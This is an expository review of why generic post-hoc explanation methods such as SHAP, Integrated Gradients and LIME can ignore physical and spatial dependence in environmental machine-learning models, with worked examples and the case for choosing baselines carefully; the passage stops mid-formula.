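# Why post-hoc explanations ignore physics and geography, and proposals for physically consistent explanations of environmental models

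## Environmental data and the explanation methods applied to it

Machine-learning models now forecast the weather, map crops and land cover from satellite images, and estimate where floods, landslides and wildfires are likely. Many have too many fitted parameters for anyone to tell from them how an input affects a prediction. Researchers therefore run a second procedure on the trained model to produce a *post-hoc explanation*, which describes how much each input, such as a satellite band, patch of ocean or soil variable, mattered to the model's predictions.

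Computer scientists devised most post-hoc explanation methods for photographs and ordinary tables, and Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) caution in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* that they may not suit satellite images. Some critics go further and argue that these methods treat places and variables as if each could change alone, when geography and physics link them. Defenders answer that the methods work when used carefully. A third group has proposed explanations, or whole models, that respect physical law. The dispute depends on what environmental data look like and what the standard methods compute.

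### The data

A satellite image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds one number per *band*, a range of wavelengths that the sensor records. An ordinary photograph has three bands, while satellite sensors may record hundreds. Some instruments send out their own radar or laser pulses and measure the echo. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024), a review of explanation methods in remote sensing, notes that a single image can cover thousands of square kilometres. Analysts often combine bands into an index, most commonly NDVI, which measures how green the vegetation is by dividing the difference between near-infrared and red reflectance by their sum.

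Weather data usually come as fields, with values for temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at every cell of a global grid, often at several heights. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained its machine-learning forecasting system on such records going back to 1979. A forecasting model typically takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state some hours later, which becomes the input for the next step.

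The simplest form of environmental data is a table of located measurements. In a landslide table, for example, each row is a place, each column is a property such as slope, rock type, rainfall or distance to a river, and a final column records whether a landslide happened there. Models built from many decision trees, such as random forests and XGBoost, dominate this kind of work on natural hazards, according to *The Transparency Revolution in Geohazard Science* (Tosan, Nourani and colleagues, 2026). Field measurements are expensive, so the rows tend to be few and scattered. The data are also unbalanced, and *Artificial intelligence to advance Earth observation* (Tuia, Schindler and colleagues, 2023) notes that the rare cases, such as weather extremes or uncommon crop diseases, may be the ones that matter.

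### How places and variables depend on one another

*Spatial autocorrelation* is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. In 1970 the geographer Waldo Tobler expressed this as what is now called the first law of geography, which holds that all things are connected but that the connection is stronger between those close together. A temperature reading from one village is a good estimate for the next village but a poor one for a city 500 kilometres away. Neighbouring grid cells therefore carry almost the same information, and a model can often predict equally well from either.

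*Spatial heterogeneity* is variation from place to place in the relation between variables. For example, a wet week in June helps wheat on a dry plain but harms it in a waterlogged valley, so the effect of rainfall changes sign between the two places. Höhl and colleagues describe a landslide study in which the contributions of slope, rock type and rainfall varied across the map. The researchers who conducted the study attributed this variation to local topography, geology and vegetation.

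A *teleconnection* is a statistical link between the climates of distant regions. During El Niño, for example, the surface of the eastern tropical Pacific is unusually warm, and eastern Australia more often has a dry winter and spring. A satellite image of an Australian field doesn't show the temperature of the Pacific, so a model that uses only the image has no data on one of the causes of what it has to predict.

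Variables at a single place also constrain each other. The dew point (the temperature at which condensation starts) does not exceed the air temperature in ordinary conditions, because cooler air can hold less vapour. Other constraints are arithmetic. A pixel's NDVI is calculated from its red and near-infrared values, so it cannot change while both stay the same.

Because environmental variables are tied to one another, ordinary values can form an impossible combination. For example, an air temperature of 5 °C is ordinary in January and a dew point of 20 °C is ordinary in July, but no place has both at once. A *realistic state* is a combination of input values that could occur in nature, which researchers describe as lying "on the data manifold". *Explainable AI Applications in GIS* (Cheng, 2025) lists variables that are not independent across space and time among the extra difficulties for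 explanation methods in geography.

### Sensitivity and attribution

Most post-hoc explanations report either sensitivity or attribution, which are easy to confuse. *Sensitivity* is how much a model's output changes when an input changes slightly. *Attribution* divides a prediction, or its difference from some reference, into contributions from the inputs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulas for both. Each formula applies to a single number, so a researcher explaining a forecast of a whole field first picks one, such as tomorrow's temperature in one cell or the mean rainfall over a river basin. Here $f(\mathbf{x})$ denotes that number, and $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$.

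The *gradient*, also called saliency, is the basic measure of sensitivity:

$$A_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x})}{\partial x_i}$$

It gives the change in output per unit change in input $i$ from the present conditions, with the other inputs held fixed. Meteorologists were using this quantity long before neural networks. They compute it for physics-based forecasts with an *adjoint model*, which traces a forecast's sensitivity back to the initial conditions.

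*Input×Gradient* turns sensitivity into a simple attribution by multiplying each gradient by the value of its input:

$$A_i(\mathbf{x}) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x})}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model with no constant term, the products sum exactly to the prediction. In other models, they only approximate the difference between the prediction and the model's output when every input is zero. This all-zero input is a hidden *baseline*, meaning the reference input, or set of inputs, against which an attribution is measured. If the modeller has rescaled every variable to a mean of zero, as is common, the baseline is the average state.

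*Integrated Gradients* makes the baseline explicit. The researcher chooses a reference state $\mathbf{x}'$, and the method moves in a straight line from there to the actual input, averaging the gradient along the way:

$$A_i(\mathbf{x}) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients computes each input variable's credit by multiplying its difference from the baseline by the model's average sensitivity to that variable along the straight path from the baseline $\mathbf{x}'$ to the input $\mathbf{x}$. The credits sum to $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')$, so a different baseline will generally produce a different explanation.

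The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the inputs are the players:

$$A_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(\mathbf{x}) - f_S(\mathbf{x})\big]$$

$S$ runs over every subset of the inputs that excludes input $i$, including the empty subset, and $f_S$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in output when input $i$ is revealed after those in $S$. The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of the same size as $S$, so the formula averages this change within each size and then across the $d$ possible sizes. This equals the average change over every possible order of revealing the inputs. With 20 inputs there are about a million subsets to evaluate, and the number doubles with each further input, so nearly everyone uses an approximation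 from the SHAP family.

A trained model needs a value for every input, so the unknown inputs must be filled in. *Marginal* Shapley values do this independently of the known inputs, while *conditional* Shapley values use what the known inputs imply about the missing ones. If the air temperature is known to be 5 °C and the dew point is missing, for example, the marginal version draws dew points from the whole data set, including those from July, while the conditional version draws them from days when the air was at about 5 °C.

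A simple example shows how the four formulas differ. Evaporation from a lake grows roughly with the product of wind speed and air dryness, so let $f$ be that product, in arbitrary units. Today, the wind is 4 and the dryness is 3, so $f = 12$. On the baseline day, the wind is 2 and the dryness is 1, so $f = 2$.

| Method | Wind | Dryness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 4 | no meaningful total |
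| Input×Gradient | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Shapley value (single baseline) | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The gradient row contains rates, in evaporation per unit of wind or of dryness, so adding them makes no sense. Input×Gradient gives the two variables equal credit, and the total is twice the prediction of 12 because the linear approximation behind the method fails for a product. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both divide the 10 units by which today's prediction exceeds the baseline day's. They agree here because the function is so simple, but they can differ for other functions.

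The same split appears in a less trivial system. Higgs and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 equations, a three-variable model of convection whose state loops around one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. The gradient is largest between the lobes, where a slight nudge decides which way the system goes. Input×Gradient assigns almost no attribution to the variables $x$ and $y$ there because both are close to zero. Across 500 sampled states, the gradient was nearly uncorrelated with the attributions that have a hidden baseline when the comparison accounted for sign. Both results are valid, but a forecaster needs a sensitivity to find where an extra measurement would most change the forecast and an attribution to understand why today's forecast is unusual.

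### Other methods in common use

*Permutation importance* works on a whole data set. The researcher shuffles one column, so that each place receives, for example, another place's rainfall, and records how much the model's accuracy drops. A large drop means the model relied on that column.

*LIME* explains a single prediction by approximating the model near that input with a simpler, interpretable one, usually linear. It generates many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits the simpler model to the results. For images, it creates these copies by switching *superpixels*, blocks of neighbouring cells treated as single features, on and off.

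*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) passes a neural network's output backwards layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. In the basic form, the total stays the same from layer to layer, so the inputs' shares add up to the prediction. The user chooses the sharing rule, and some popular rules favour positive contributions or drop negative ones. These rules suit recognising a cat in an image better than forecasting temperature, where warming and cooling influences both matter.

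*Grad-CAM* applies to convolutional networks, the standard design for images, whose inner layers produce coarse maps of detected patterns. It weights each map from a late layer by how strongly the output responds to it, adds the weighted maps, and stretches the result over the original image as a heat map.

### How common the methods are

Höhl and colleagues examined 207 remote-sensing papers, 147 from a systematic search of literature from January 2017 to October 2023 and 60 from their own libraries. SHAP appeared in over 38% of them, more than any other method. The search terms named no particular method, so they did not favor SHAP. Over 90% of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence that their explanations were correct, typically a few pictures that looked sensible. The reviewers found 15 studies that tested explanations with quantitative measures.

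SHAP has kept its position since then, at least in research on natural hazards. Tosan and colleagues reviewed 87 studies published between 2021 and September 2025 and call SHAP the "de facto standard" for post-hoc explanation, though SHAP was one of their search terms, which will have biased the sample somewhat toward it. In a typical recent use, *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) applies SHAP to models that map crops and irrigation from satellite data. The study ranks the inputs by the average size of their SHAP values, ignoring sign. This common practice gives one ranking for the whole map, so an input can rank as important without the ranking showing that it raises the output in one district and lowers it in the next.

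Most geoscientists who use machine learning do not use explanation methods. In *Explainability can foster trust in artificial intelligence in geoscience*, Dramsch, Kuglitsch and colleagues (2025) surveyed research papers and found that 25.5% mentioned artificial intelligence and 6.1% mentioned explainable AI, according to ECMWF's summary of the work, *Unlocking the black box*. The debate over generic explanation methods therefore concerns a minority practice, in which one method is clearly the most popular.

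### Learning about the model, learning about the world

People want explanations for two purposes, which have different requirements. One is to learn about the model. Cheng describes a well-known image recognition network that labelled pictures as horses because of a source tag printed on them; a heat map revealed this by highlighting the tag. Höhl and colleagues describe a similar environmental case, in which researchers trained a network on simulated images to detect ground deformation at volcanoes. Grad-CAM showed that the network was reacting to patterns in real images that were missing from the simulations. The researchers added real data to the training set, and the predictions improved. Learning about the model requires *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes.

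The other purpose is to learn about the world through the model. For example, a researcher might train a model to predict wildfires, find that soil moisture and humidity have the largest SHAP values, and conclude that they are among the main drivers of fire. This conclusion requires a faithful explanation, but the model must also have learned the relation that holds in nature rather than a proxy that predicts equally well. *A Tutorial on Best Practices and Pitfalls in Applying Machine Learning* warns that high accuracy does not guarantee this. Even a real statistical relation may not be causal. Höhl and colleagues state that explanation methods do not provide causes, though they can suggest where an expert might look for them.

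The papers that Höhl and colleagues reviewed aimed to check models much more often than to make discoveries. Explanations are sometimes used for discovery in other sciences too. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) screened 1,151 articles on interpretable machine learning from various sciences and found 56 that used explanations to form new hypotheses about nature, 39 of them with SHAP. It treats the 56 as a lower bound because an automated filter discarded most of the articles before anyone read them.

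Experts often judge an explanation by whether it looks right. This tests its *plausibility*, or how well it agrees with what experts believe about the physical process. In one study that Höhl and colleagues describe, five crop-modelling experts scored the importance of a yield model's inputs, and the researchers compared those scores with SHAP's. Close agreement is reassuring, but it cannot establish faithfulness. Higgs and colleagues point out that an explanation may match a scientist's prior understanding and still misdescribe how the model reached its output.

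### Three meanings of "physically consistent"

Proposals to repair explanations for environmental models often promise physical consistency, and the phrase covers three separate properties.

An explanation method uses **realistic inputs** if it queries the model only with states that could occur in nature. A Shapley calculation that pairs January air with a July dew point lacks this property. Integrated Gradients can lack it too, even when it starts and ends at real weather maps, because a state halfway along the straight line between them may never occur in the atmosphere. A method can have this property whether or not the model is good.

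An explanation agrees with known processes when the variables and places it identifies as important, and the signs of their effects, match what we would expect from physics or field experience. This property is also called plausibility. It depends on both the explanation method and the model, so either may be at fault when it is missing.

Some models being explained are designed to satisfy known physical laws. They may be built to conserve water or energy, or they may combine a learned component with physical equations, as Tuia and colleagues recommend for quantities such as river flow that physicists can already partly describe. Cheng gives a simple example of a streamflow network whose connections follow the river from upstream to downstream.

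An explanation can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose a model predicts snowfall from longitude because the cold stations in its training data were all in the east. An explanation built only from realistic inputs may correctly rank longitude as the most important input. This ranking conflicts with what is known about snow, but the fault lies in the model, not the explanation. An explanation that ranked temperature first would seem plausible to a meteorologist but would mislead anyone who planned to use the model further west. Even a model that conserves water can be explained badly if its users measure attributions against a baseline that no river basin could reach.

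## The charge that generic methods ignore physics and geography

Earth scientists have made this complaint themselves. *Bridging the Gap*, a review by Huang, Jiang and colleagues based on 863 publications, argues that popular explanation methods assume independent inputs, while the parts of the Earth system depend strongly on one another. They say that changing one input at a time produces physically implausible samples and attributes a prediction to many separate places and moments when the real cause was one connected process, such as a flood or a landslide. Some of these faults can be proved with a few lines of algebra, while the evidence for others comes from experiments.

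### Where adjacency can enter

Take a map of $d$ grid cells and a model $f$ that turns the map into one number. Give every cell a new label, so that cell $i$ becomes cell $\pi(i)$, and rewrite the model so that it looks up each cell under its new label. Call the rewritten model $f^\pi$ and the relabelled map $\mathbf{x}^\pi$. Relabel the background maps, which supply values for missing cells, in the same way. For any set $S$ of known cells,

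$$f^{\pi}_{\pi(S)}(\mathbf{x}^\pi) = f_S(\mathbf{x}),$$

because both sides run the same computation on the same numbers. The Shapley formula weights each set by its size alone, and relabelling doesn't change the size of a set. It follows that

$$A_{\pi(i)}(\mathbf{x}^\pi; f^\pi) = A_i(\mathbf{x}; f).$$

Rearranging the grid cells and rewriting the model to match does not change the credit each cell's value receives. Suppose a model of a four-cell strip multiplies the rainfall in cells 1 and 2, which is 3 and 4 units today, and the baseline is a dry day. The prediction is 12, and each of the two cells gets a credit of 6. If the same two values move to opposite ends of the strip and the model multiplies the end cells instead, each still gets 6. The attribution formula does not include the distance between cells, so whether the two wet cells touch makes no difference.

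Neighbourhood can therefore affect a Shapley value only through the model or the background data. A convolutional network encodes neighbourhood because its filters combine values from adjacent cells. Scrambling the map without adjusting the network to match would change both the output and the Shapley values. The background data can also carry spatial structure. Filling in all the missing cells from one real map preserves the pattern among those cells but breaks their link to the known cells. Conditional Shapley values are meant to preserve that link too.

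So the formula treats cells as exchangeable only in the sense that their labels carry no geographic meaning. It does not assume that the cells have equal effects, or that a model would work on a scrambled map. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and single-cell permutation importance also treat cells this way. LIME with superpixels is an exception, because the person who draws the blocks groups neighbouring cells.

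The charge has more force for tabular data. A random forest trained on landslide records has no filters, so it cannot use conditions at neighbouring sites unless the modeller adds coordinates or neighbours' values as columns. Without those columns, two sites fifty metres apart receive separate explanations, just as two sites on different continents would. This case is common, since Huang and colleagues find that SHAP and similar methods are used most often with tree-based models.

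### Impossible inputs

Suppose a model predicts fog from air temperature, dew point and wind. To explain its prediction for a morning when the air is at 12 °C, a marginal Shapley calculation may pair that temperature with a dew point of 22 °C from an August day. That dew point corresponds to a water vapour pressure of about 26.4 hectopascals, but air at 12 °C is saturated at about 14.0, so the relative humidity would be about 188%. Even inside a cloud, humidity rarely exceeds 100% by more than a percent or so. The model still makes a prediction for this state, although the training data contain nothing like it, and the explanation includes that prediction.

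Mixtures of this kind are built into the method. In the Shapley formula, only the empty set and the full set give the model purely observed states. Every other subset combines part of today with part of another day. With 20 inputs, that means all but two of about a million subsets. Many of the hybrids are harmless, because wind speed can pair with a wide range of temperatures, but the marginal version has no step that removes the harmful ones. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023) likewise note in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* that a value borrowed from another sample is realistic, but the resulting combination may not be.

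The harm comes from *extrapolation*, which is prediction where the model had little or no training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, showed how this happens with permutation importance. In their example, a table has columns for gender and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

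Hooker and Mentch then simulated data for which they knew the correct ranking of the inputs. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Inputs 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1, and input 9 had a weight of 1.2. When all ten inputs were independent, permutation importance recovered the true order for random forests, neural networks and linear regression. When they gave inputs 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9 without changing the weights, permutation importance for forests and neural networks ranked those two above inputs 3 to 5, and often above input 9. The ranking for linear regression stayed correct.

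A smaller simulation shows where the error arises. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ followed $x_1$ closely, so the 200 training points lay along the diagonal of a square. Near the diagonal, the forest's predictions correctly varied little with $x_2$. Two of the square's corners had almost no data, and there each tree returned a local average from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on where its splits fell. Shuffling $x_2$ moved points into those corners and changed their predictions, so $x_2$ looked important although it had no effect on the outcome.

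Temperature and dew point also lie in a band, and a temperature of 12 °C with a dew point of 22 °C falls well outside it. Linear regression avoids the distortion in these simulations because it extends the same flat surface everywhere, and the true relation was linear. The distortion requires both dependent inputs and a flexible model, a combination that Hooker and Mentch call very common. In their simulations, the bias from weak correlations disappeared as the sample grew. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that SHAP has the same problem, since it also averages predictions over substituted values.

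Integrated Gradients can also create hybrids, because it follows a straight path from the baseline to the input. Suppose the baseline is yesterday's pressure map, with a deep low over Ireland, and today the low is over Denmark. Halfway along the path, the map shows two lows, one over each country and each half as deep, whereas the real atmosphere had a single deep low that moved from Ireland to Denmark.

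A straight path from a baseline to an input can break an exact formula that relates the variables. Suppose a crop model takes red reflectance, near-infrared reflectance and NDVI, which is calculated from the two reflectances, as separate inputs. The baseline surface reflects 0.10 in both bands, so its NDVI is 0. The crop reflects 0.05 in red and 0.45 in near-infrared, so its NDVI is 0.80. At the midpoint of the path, the reflectances are 0.075 and 0.275, which give an NDVI of 0.57, but the model receives 0.40 because each input is interpolated separately.

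A straight path from the baseline to the input doesn't always break a physical rule. If the dew point is no higher than the temperature at both ends, the same is true at every point between them, so every intermediate pair is possible. Whether a path passes through impossible values depends on the variables and the baseline. Higgs and colleagues therefore list baseline choice and unrealistic inputs separately as things that can distort the size or direction of an explanation in geoscientific regression.

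### Single cells

A method that changes one cell at a time can miss important patterns even if it stays close to realistic states. Krell and colleagues study FogNet, a neural network that predicts coastal fog in south Texas. Its input is a grid of 32 by 32 cells with 384 layers of weather variables, or 393,216 numbers. They compare the problem to detecting clouds in an image, where a single grey pixel means little but a group of grey pixels with a certain texture is a cloud. Altering one cell may leave the output almost unchanged even when that cell belongs to a pattern the prediction depends on, so a low score means only that the cell is unimportant in isolation.

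Spatial autocorrelation adds a second difficulty. When one cell is altered, its neighbours still carry nearly the same information, so permutation importance can give a low score to every cell in an influential region. Shapley values handle this better, as Krell and colleagues illustrate with a team that has two excellent players, either of whom could win the game alone. Removing one player at a time suggests that neither matters, but the Shapley calculation also covers the case in which both are absent, so both get credit.

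Even then, the credit is divided among many inputs. Suppose a model uses the average temperature of 100 neighbouring ocean cells, all equally warm today, and this patch adds 2 units to a rainfall forecast. Each cell gets a Shapley value of 0.02. A single input from a mountain weather station that adds 0.2 units will rank above every ocean cell, although the patch contributed ten times as much. Huang and colleagues describe this as "attribution dispersion". The Shapley values are correct for single cells and sum to the patch's 2 units, but a ranked list of inputs does not show that total. This is one reason for proposals to group the cells beforehand.

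### Latitude and longitude as separate inputs

Many data tables include coordinates, but Mohammadi and Aslansefat (2026) object in *Geo-SMILE* that LIME and SHAP treat them as ordinary features, even though location defines a place's neighbourhood and context.

Suppose, for example, that risk rises towards the north-east, and a model adds a site's distance east of the data's centre to its distance north. A site 10 km east and 10 km north scores 20, and Shapley values give 10 to each coordinate. If a second researcher measures the same places on axes turned by 45 degrees, so that one axis points north-east, the site lies 14.1 km along that axis and 0 km along the other. The same model, rewritten for the new axes, still gives 20, but all of the credit goes to the north-east coordinate. The split between the coordinates depends on how the axes are drawn and has no geographic meaning.

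Treating latitude and longitude as separate predictors also creates impossible sites. Suppose a European data set contains sites in Lisbon and Helsinki. Lisbon's longitude and Helsinki's latitude give a point in the Atlantic north-west of Scotland, and the opposite pairing gives one in the Aegean Sea. The marginal calculation can query the model at both points while keeping Lisbon's soil and slope. Mohammadi and Aslansefat add that other predictors depend strongly on the coordinates, as temperature does on latitude, so Shapley values computed as if the predictors were independent can be biased. They also warn that unstable scores can look like real geographic variation when mapped. Methods that assign credit to location as a single input avoid the arbitrary split between latitude and longitude.

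### Tests on satellite images

Klotz and colleagues tested five generic methods (LIME, LRP, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and DeepLIFT) on satellite scenes, and also checked the metrics researchers use to judge explanations. They trained image classifiers on three collections: ten-band scenes from Europe, colour scenes from Thailand, Indonesia and India, and four-band scenes from China. A scene could have several labels, such as farmland and forest. Occlusion slides a patch of constant colour across the image and records how far the model's confidence falls. DeepLIFT passes the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction back through the network.

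In one colour scene, the classifier gave "agricultural land" a confidence of 0.90. Covering part of the farmland with a black rectangle raised the confidence to 0.99. Interpreted literally, the Occlusion result would mean that the covered farmland was evidence against the "agricultural land" class. Black is also a poor substitute for missing data in other bands, because zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image and near-infrared bands always receive some radiation.

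Klotz and colleagues trace other failures to the layout of satellite scenes. A photograph of a dog shows an object against a background, but a land-cover scene may be farmland from edge to edge. When LIME covers one field, many others remain visible, so the model's confidence hardly changes and LIME assigns nearly equal importance to every superpixel. LRP distributes a fixed total of relevance, so large areas receive less per pixel. In one scene with similar scores for farmland and town, the larger farmland area received at most 0.02 per pixel, while the town received up to 0.18. Grad-CAM averages its gradients over the whole image and can merge separate objects. In a scene with five aeroplanes, it located only one.

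They then tested ten metrics, two for each of five properties. A reliable metric should give stable scores when a small disturbance does not change the predicted label, and different scores when a disturbance does change it. A perfect metric would score 1.

| Property | What the metrics measure | Reliability of the two metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly | 0.79, 0.68 |
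| Randomisation | whether the explanation changes with random model weights or another target class | 0.68, 0.60 |
| Complexity | whether the credit falls on few pixels | 0.63, 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | whether removing highlighted pixels lowers the prediction | 0.60, 0.56 |
| Localisation | whether the credit falls inside the labelled area | 0.52, 0.51 |

Localisation metrics did worst because, if forest covers the whole scene, every pixel lies inside the labelled area and any explanation gets full marks. Complexity metrics can give the wrong map a higher score. For one forest scene, a map that highlighted the forest evenly scored 0.08 for sparseness, while one that concentrated on a small patch scored 0.47. Faithfulness metrics replace pixels with other values, so they have the same faults as Occlusion. In a follow-up test of one faithfulness metric on the European scenes, filling with the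 mean instead of black raised reliability only from 0.61 to 0.64. Removing the least relevant pixels first, with the mean as the fill, raised it to 0.75.

Grad-CAM had the best average across all the metrics, and Klotz and colleagues recommend it as a general starting point. It needs no fill values, so the argument about impossible inputs does not apply to it. The ranking deserves some caution because, on one of the robustness metrics, maps of random numbers scored better than all five methods on two of the three collections. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable metric may not be valid, since nobody has a set of correct explanations to compare against.

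A later experiment isolates the effect of the fill. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, trained a network to map floods from about 450 satellite radar images. They replaced one patch at a time and measured how the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the flooded area. They repeated this with five kinds of replacement:

- the lowest value in the radar channel
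- the average value of dry land
- a value drawn from the patch's surroundings
- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in shuffled order

The resulting maps sometimes contradicted one another. Water usually looks dark in radar images, so a patch filled with the lowest value resembles water. Inserting it into dry land disrupted the network's predictions, so the explanation marked the dry land as the most important part of the scene. Schlegel and Hänsch checked this by deleting regions in order of their supposed importance. The flood map lost little accuracy at first and deteriorated sharply only when the deletions reached the water. In some groups of scenes, that did not happen until 85–95% of the top-ranked regions had been deleted. The explanation had largely measured the network's response to the artificial patch.

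Shuffling the pixels within a patch gave a different result, with importance concentrated along the water's edge. Shuffling keeps every pixel value and changes only the arrangement, so the network must rely on spatial arrangement as well as brightness. A generic method can therefore show that a model uses spatial arrangement, if the researcher chooses a disturbance that targets it.

### The size of the distortion

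Generic methods use impossible inputs by construction, but how much those inputs change the final explanation is an empirical question. It depends on the model, how strongly the inputs depend on each other, and the share of the average that the impossible inputs make up. Hooker and Mentch measured the effect for permutation importance, but on artificial data. For SHAP, Borgonovo and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic study of how strong the effect is. The flood maps show that the choice of fill can reverse an explanation, but they come from one network and one task. Krell has since examined how correlated features influence explanations of geospatial models, where the problem may come from the trained network as well as the explanation method.

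## The defence of generic methods used with care

An attribution divides up the difference between a prediction and a baseline, which somebody has to choose. Defenders of the generic methods argue that many explanations that look physically wrong are correct for a baseline that nobody stated.

*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) shows that attributions depend on the baseline even in a model as easy to read as a linear one with no constant term, $f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Against a baseline $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, input $i$ contributes $w_i(x_i - \hat{x}_i)$, which equals $w_i x_i$ when the baseline is zero. Suppose a model predicts 2 units of river flow per millimetre of rain, and 30 mm fell today. The rain contributed 60 units compared with a dry day, 10 compared with an average day of 25 mm, and −20 compared with yesterday's 40 mm.

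### Four baselines for one temperature map

Mamalakis and colleagues then used 80 runs of the CESM2 climate model, covering 1850 to 2100. All the runs have the same greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and sunlight, but natural swings such as El Niño occur at different times in each. Averaging the runs cancels most of those swings and leaves the *forced* temperature, the part due to outside influences on the climate.

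They trained a small neural network on 70 of the runs. Its input was a 10,512-cell map of one year's temperatures from a single run, and its target was that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the runs. To do well, the network had to ignore any El Niño in the map. Its average error on the other ten runs was about 0.07 °C.

For the 2022 map from one run, the network predicted 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this number with Integrated Gradients and with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. They used four baselines:

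| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the most credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

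Using a zero baseline explains why the Earth is not at freezing point. Sunlight and the greenhouse effect maintain heat in the tropics and subtropics, which is correct but of little use to someone studying climate change. That person needs the 1850–1880 baseline, which shows which regions made 2022 warmer than the early industrial period. The Himalayas matter a great deal with this baseline and much less with the zero baseline.

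The high latitudes receive little attribution when the baseline is the 1850–1880 mean, although they warmed strongly. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that the network relied little on temperatures there because they vary so much from year to year that they are a poor indicator of the forced signal.

With 2025 as the baseline, the explanation should identify the regions that made 2022 cooler than 2025. In this run, the 2025 map has a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, yet the explanation attributes almost none of the difference to that area. The network's target excludes such swings, so a good network should ignore them, though a reader who wanted to know how the two years differed physically would call this a failure.

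LRP normally has the same implicit zero baseline as Input×Gradient, so comparing either method's map with a SHAP map that uses 1850–1880 as its baseline would compare explanations of different things. Mamalakis and colleagues found that geoscience papers typically did not discuss the baseline. For forecasting, Higgs and colleagues suggest using the average for the time of year, a reference forecast or another member of the same forecast ensemble as the baseline.

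### Geography that the model has learned

The Shapley formula contains no distances, but a model can learn spatial patterns if its inputs include coordinates. In 2022 the geographer Ziqi Li tested whether plain SHAP would reveal those patterns. He simulated data with known spatial effects, trained XGBoost with coordinates as inputs, and compared the SHAP results with two established statistical methods. The *spatial lag model* lets the outcome at each place depend partly on the outcomes at neighbouring places. *Multiscale geographically weighted regression* (MGWR) lets each variable's coefficient vary across the map and estimates how local that variation is.

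Li's approach relied on *interaction values*, which measure what two inputs do together beyond what each does alone. For inputs $i$ and $j$, the calculation averages this quantity over the subsets $S$ of the other inputs:

$$\big(f_{S\cup\{i,j\}} - f_{S\cup\{j\}}\big) - \big(f_{S\cup\{i\}} - f_S\big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of revealing input $i$ when $j$ is known, and the second is its effect when $j$ is unknown.

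Suppose a model predicts 5.0 tonnes of wheat per hectare when given neither the rainfall nor the location. It still predicts 5.0 when given only that June was wet, because the benefit in some places cancels the harm in others. It predicts 4.6 when given only that the field is on a dry plain, and 5.0 when given both facts. The interaction between rainfall and location is (5.0 − 4.6) − (5.0 − 5.0) = 0.4, so a wet June adds 0.4 tonnes per hectare on this plain. The same calculation could give a negative number in a waterlogged valley, and a map of the results would show where rain helps or harms the crop.

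Li (2023), in *GeoShapley*, reports that SHAP approximated the true spatial effects much as the spatial lag model and MGWR did. The interaction between the two coordinates acted like a fixed effect of place, and the interactions between coordinates and other variables acted like MGWR's varying coefficients. *GeoShapley* also introduces a variant that treats location as a single input. *Do Location Encoders Capture Spatial Effects?* (2026) applied that variant to a neural network and recovered one of two known coefficient maps with a correlation above 0.98 in nearly all tests that included raw coordinates.

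These results depend on reading the SHAP values correctly. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, $\beta(x - \bar{x})$. If rain lowers the output by 0.1 units per millimetre, a place with 20 mm less rain than average gets a SHAP value of +2. Someone who mapped these values might wrongly conclude that rain raises the output there. Li (2025), in *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis*, warns against this confusion.

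Li adds that a badly fitting model is not worth explaining. Even good models can differ in how they treat correlated inputs. A random forest often spreads importance among them, while XGBoost may give most of it to one. The 2022 simulations show that SHAP can reveal geographic effects a model has learned, but a model trained on messier data may not learn them.

### A correlation that algebra nearly guarantees

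A more recent study appears to give stronger support. Chen (2025), in *Reframing Spatial Dependence as Geographic Feature Attribution*, compares SHAP with *local Moran's I*, a standard measure of clustering. If $d_i$ is the amount by which the value at place $i$ exceeds the average, the measure is

$$I_i = \frac{d_i}{\sigma^2} \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, d_j,$$

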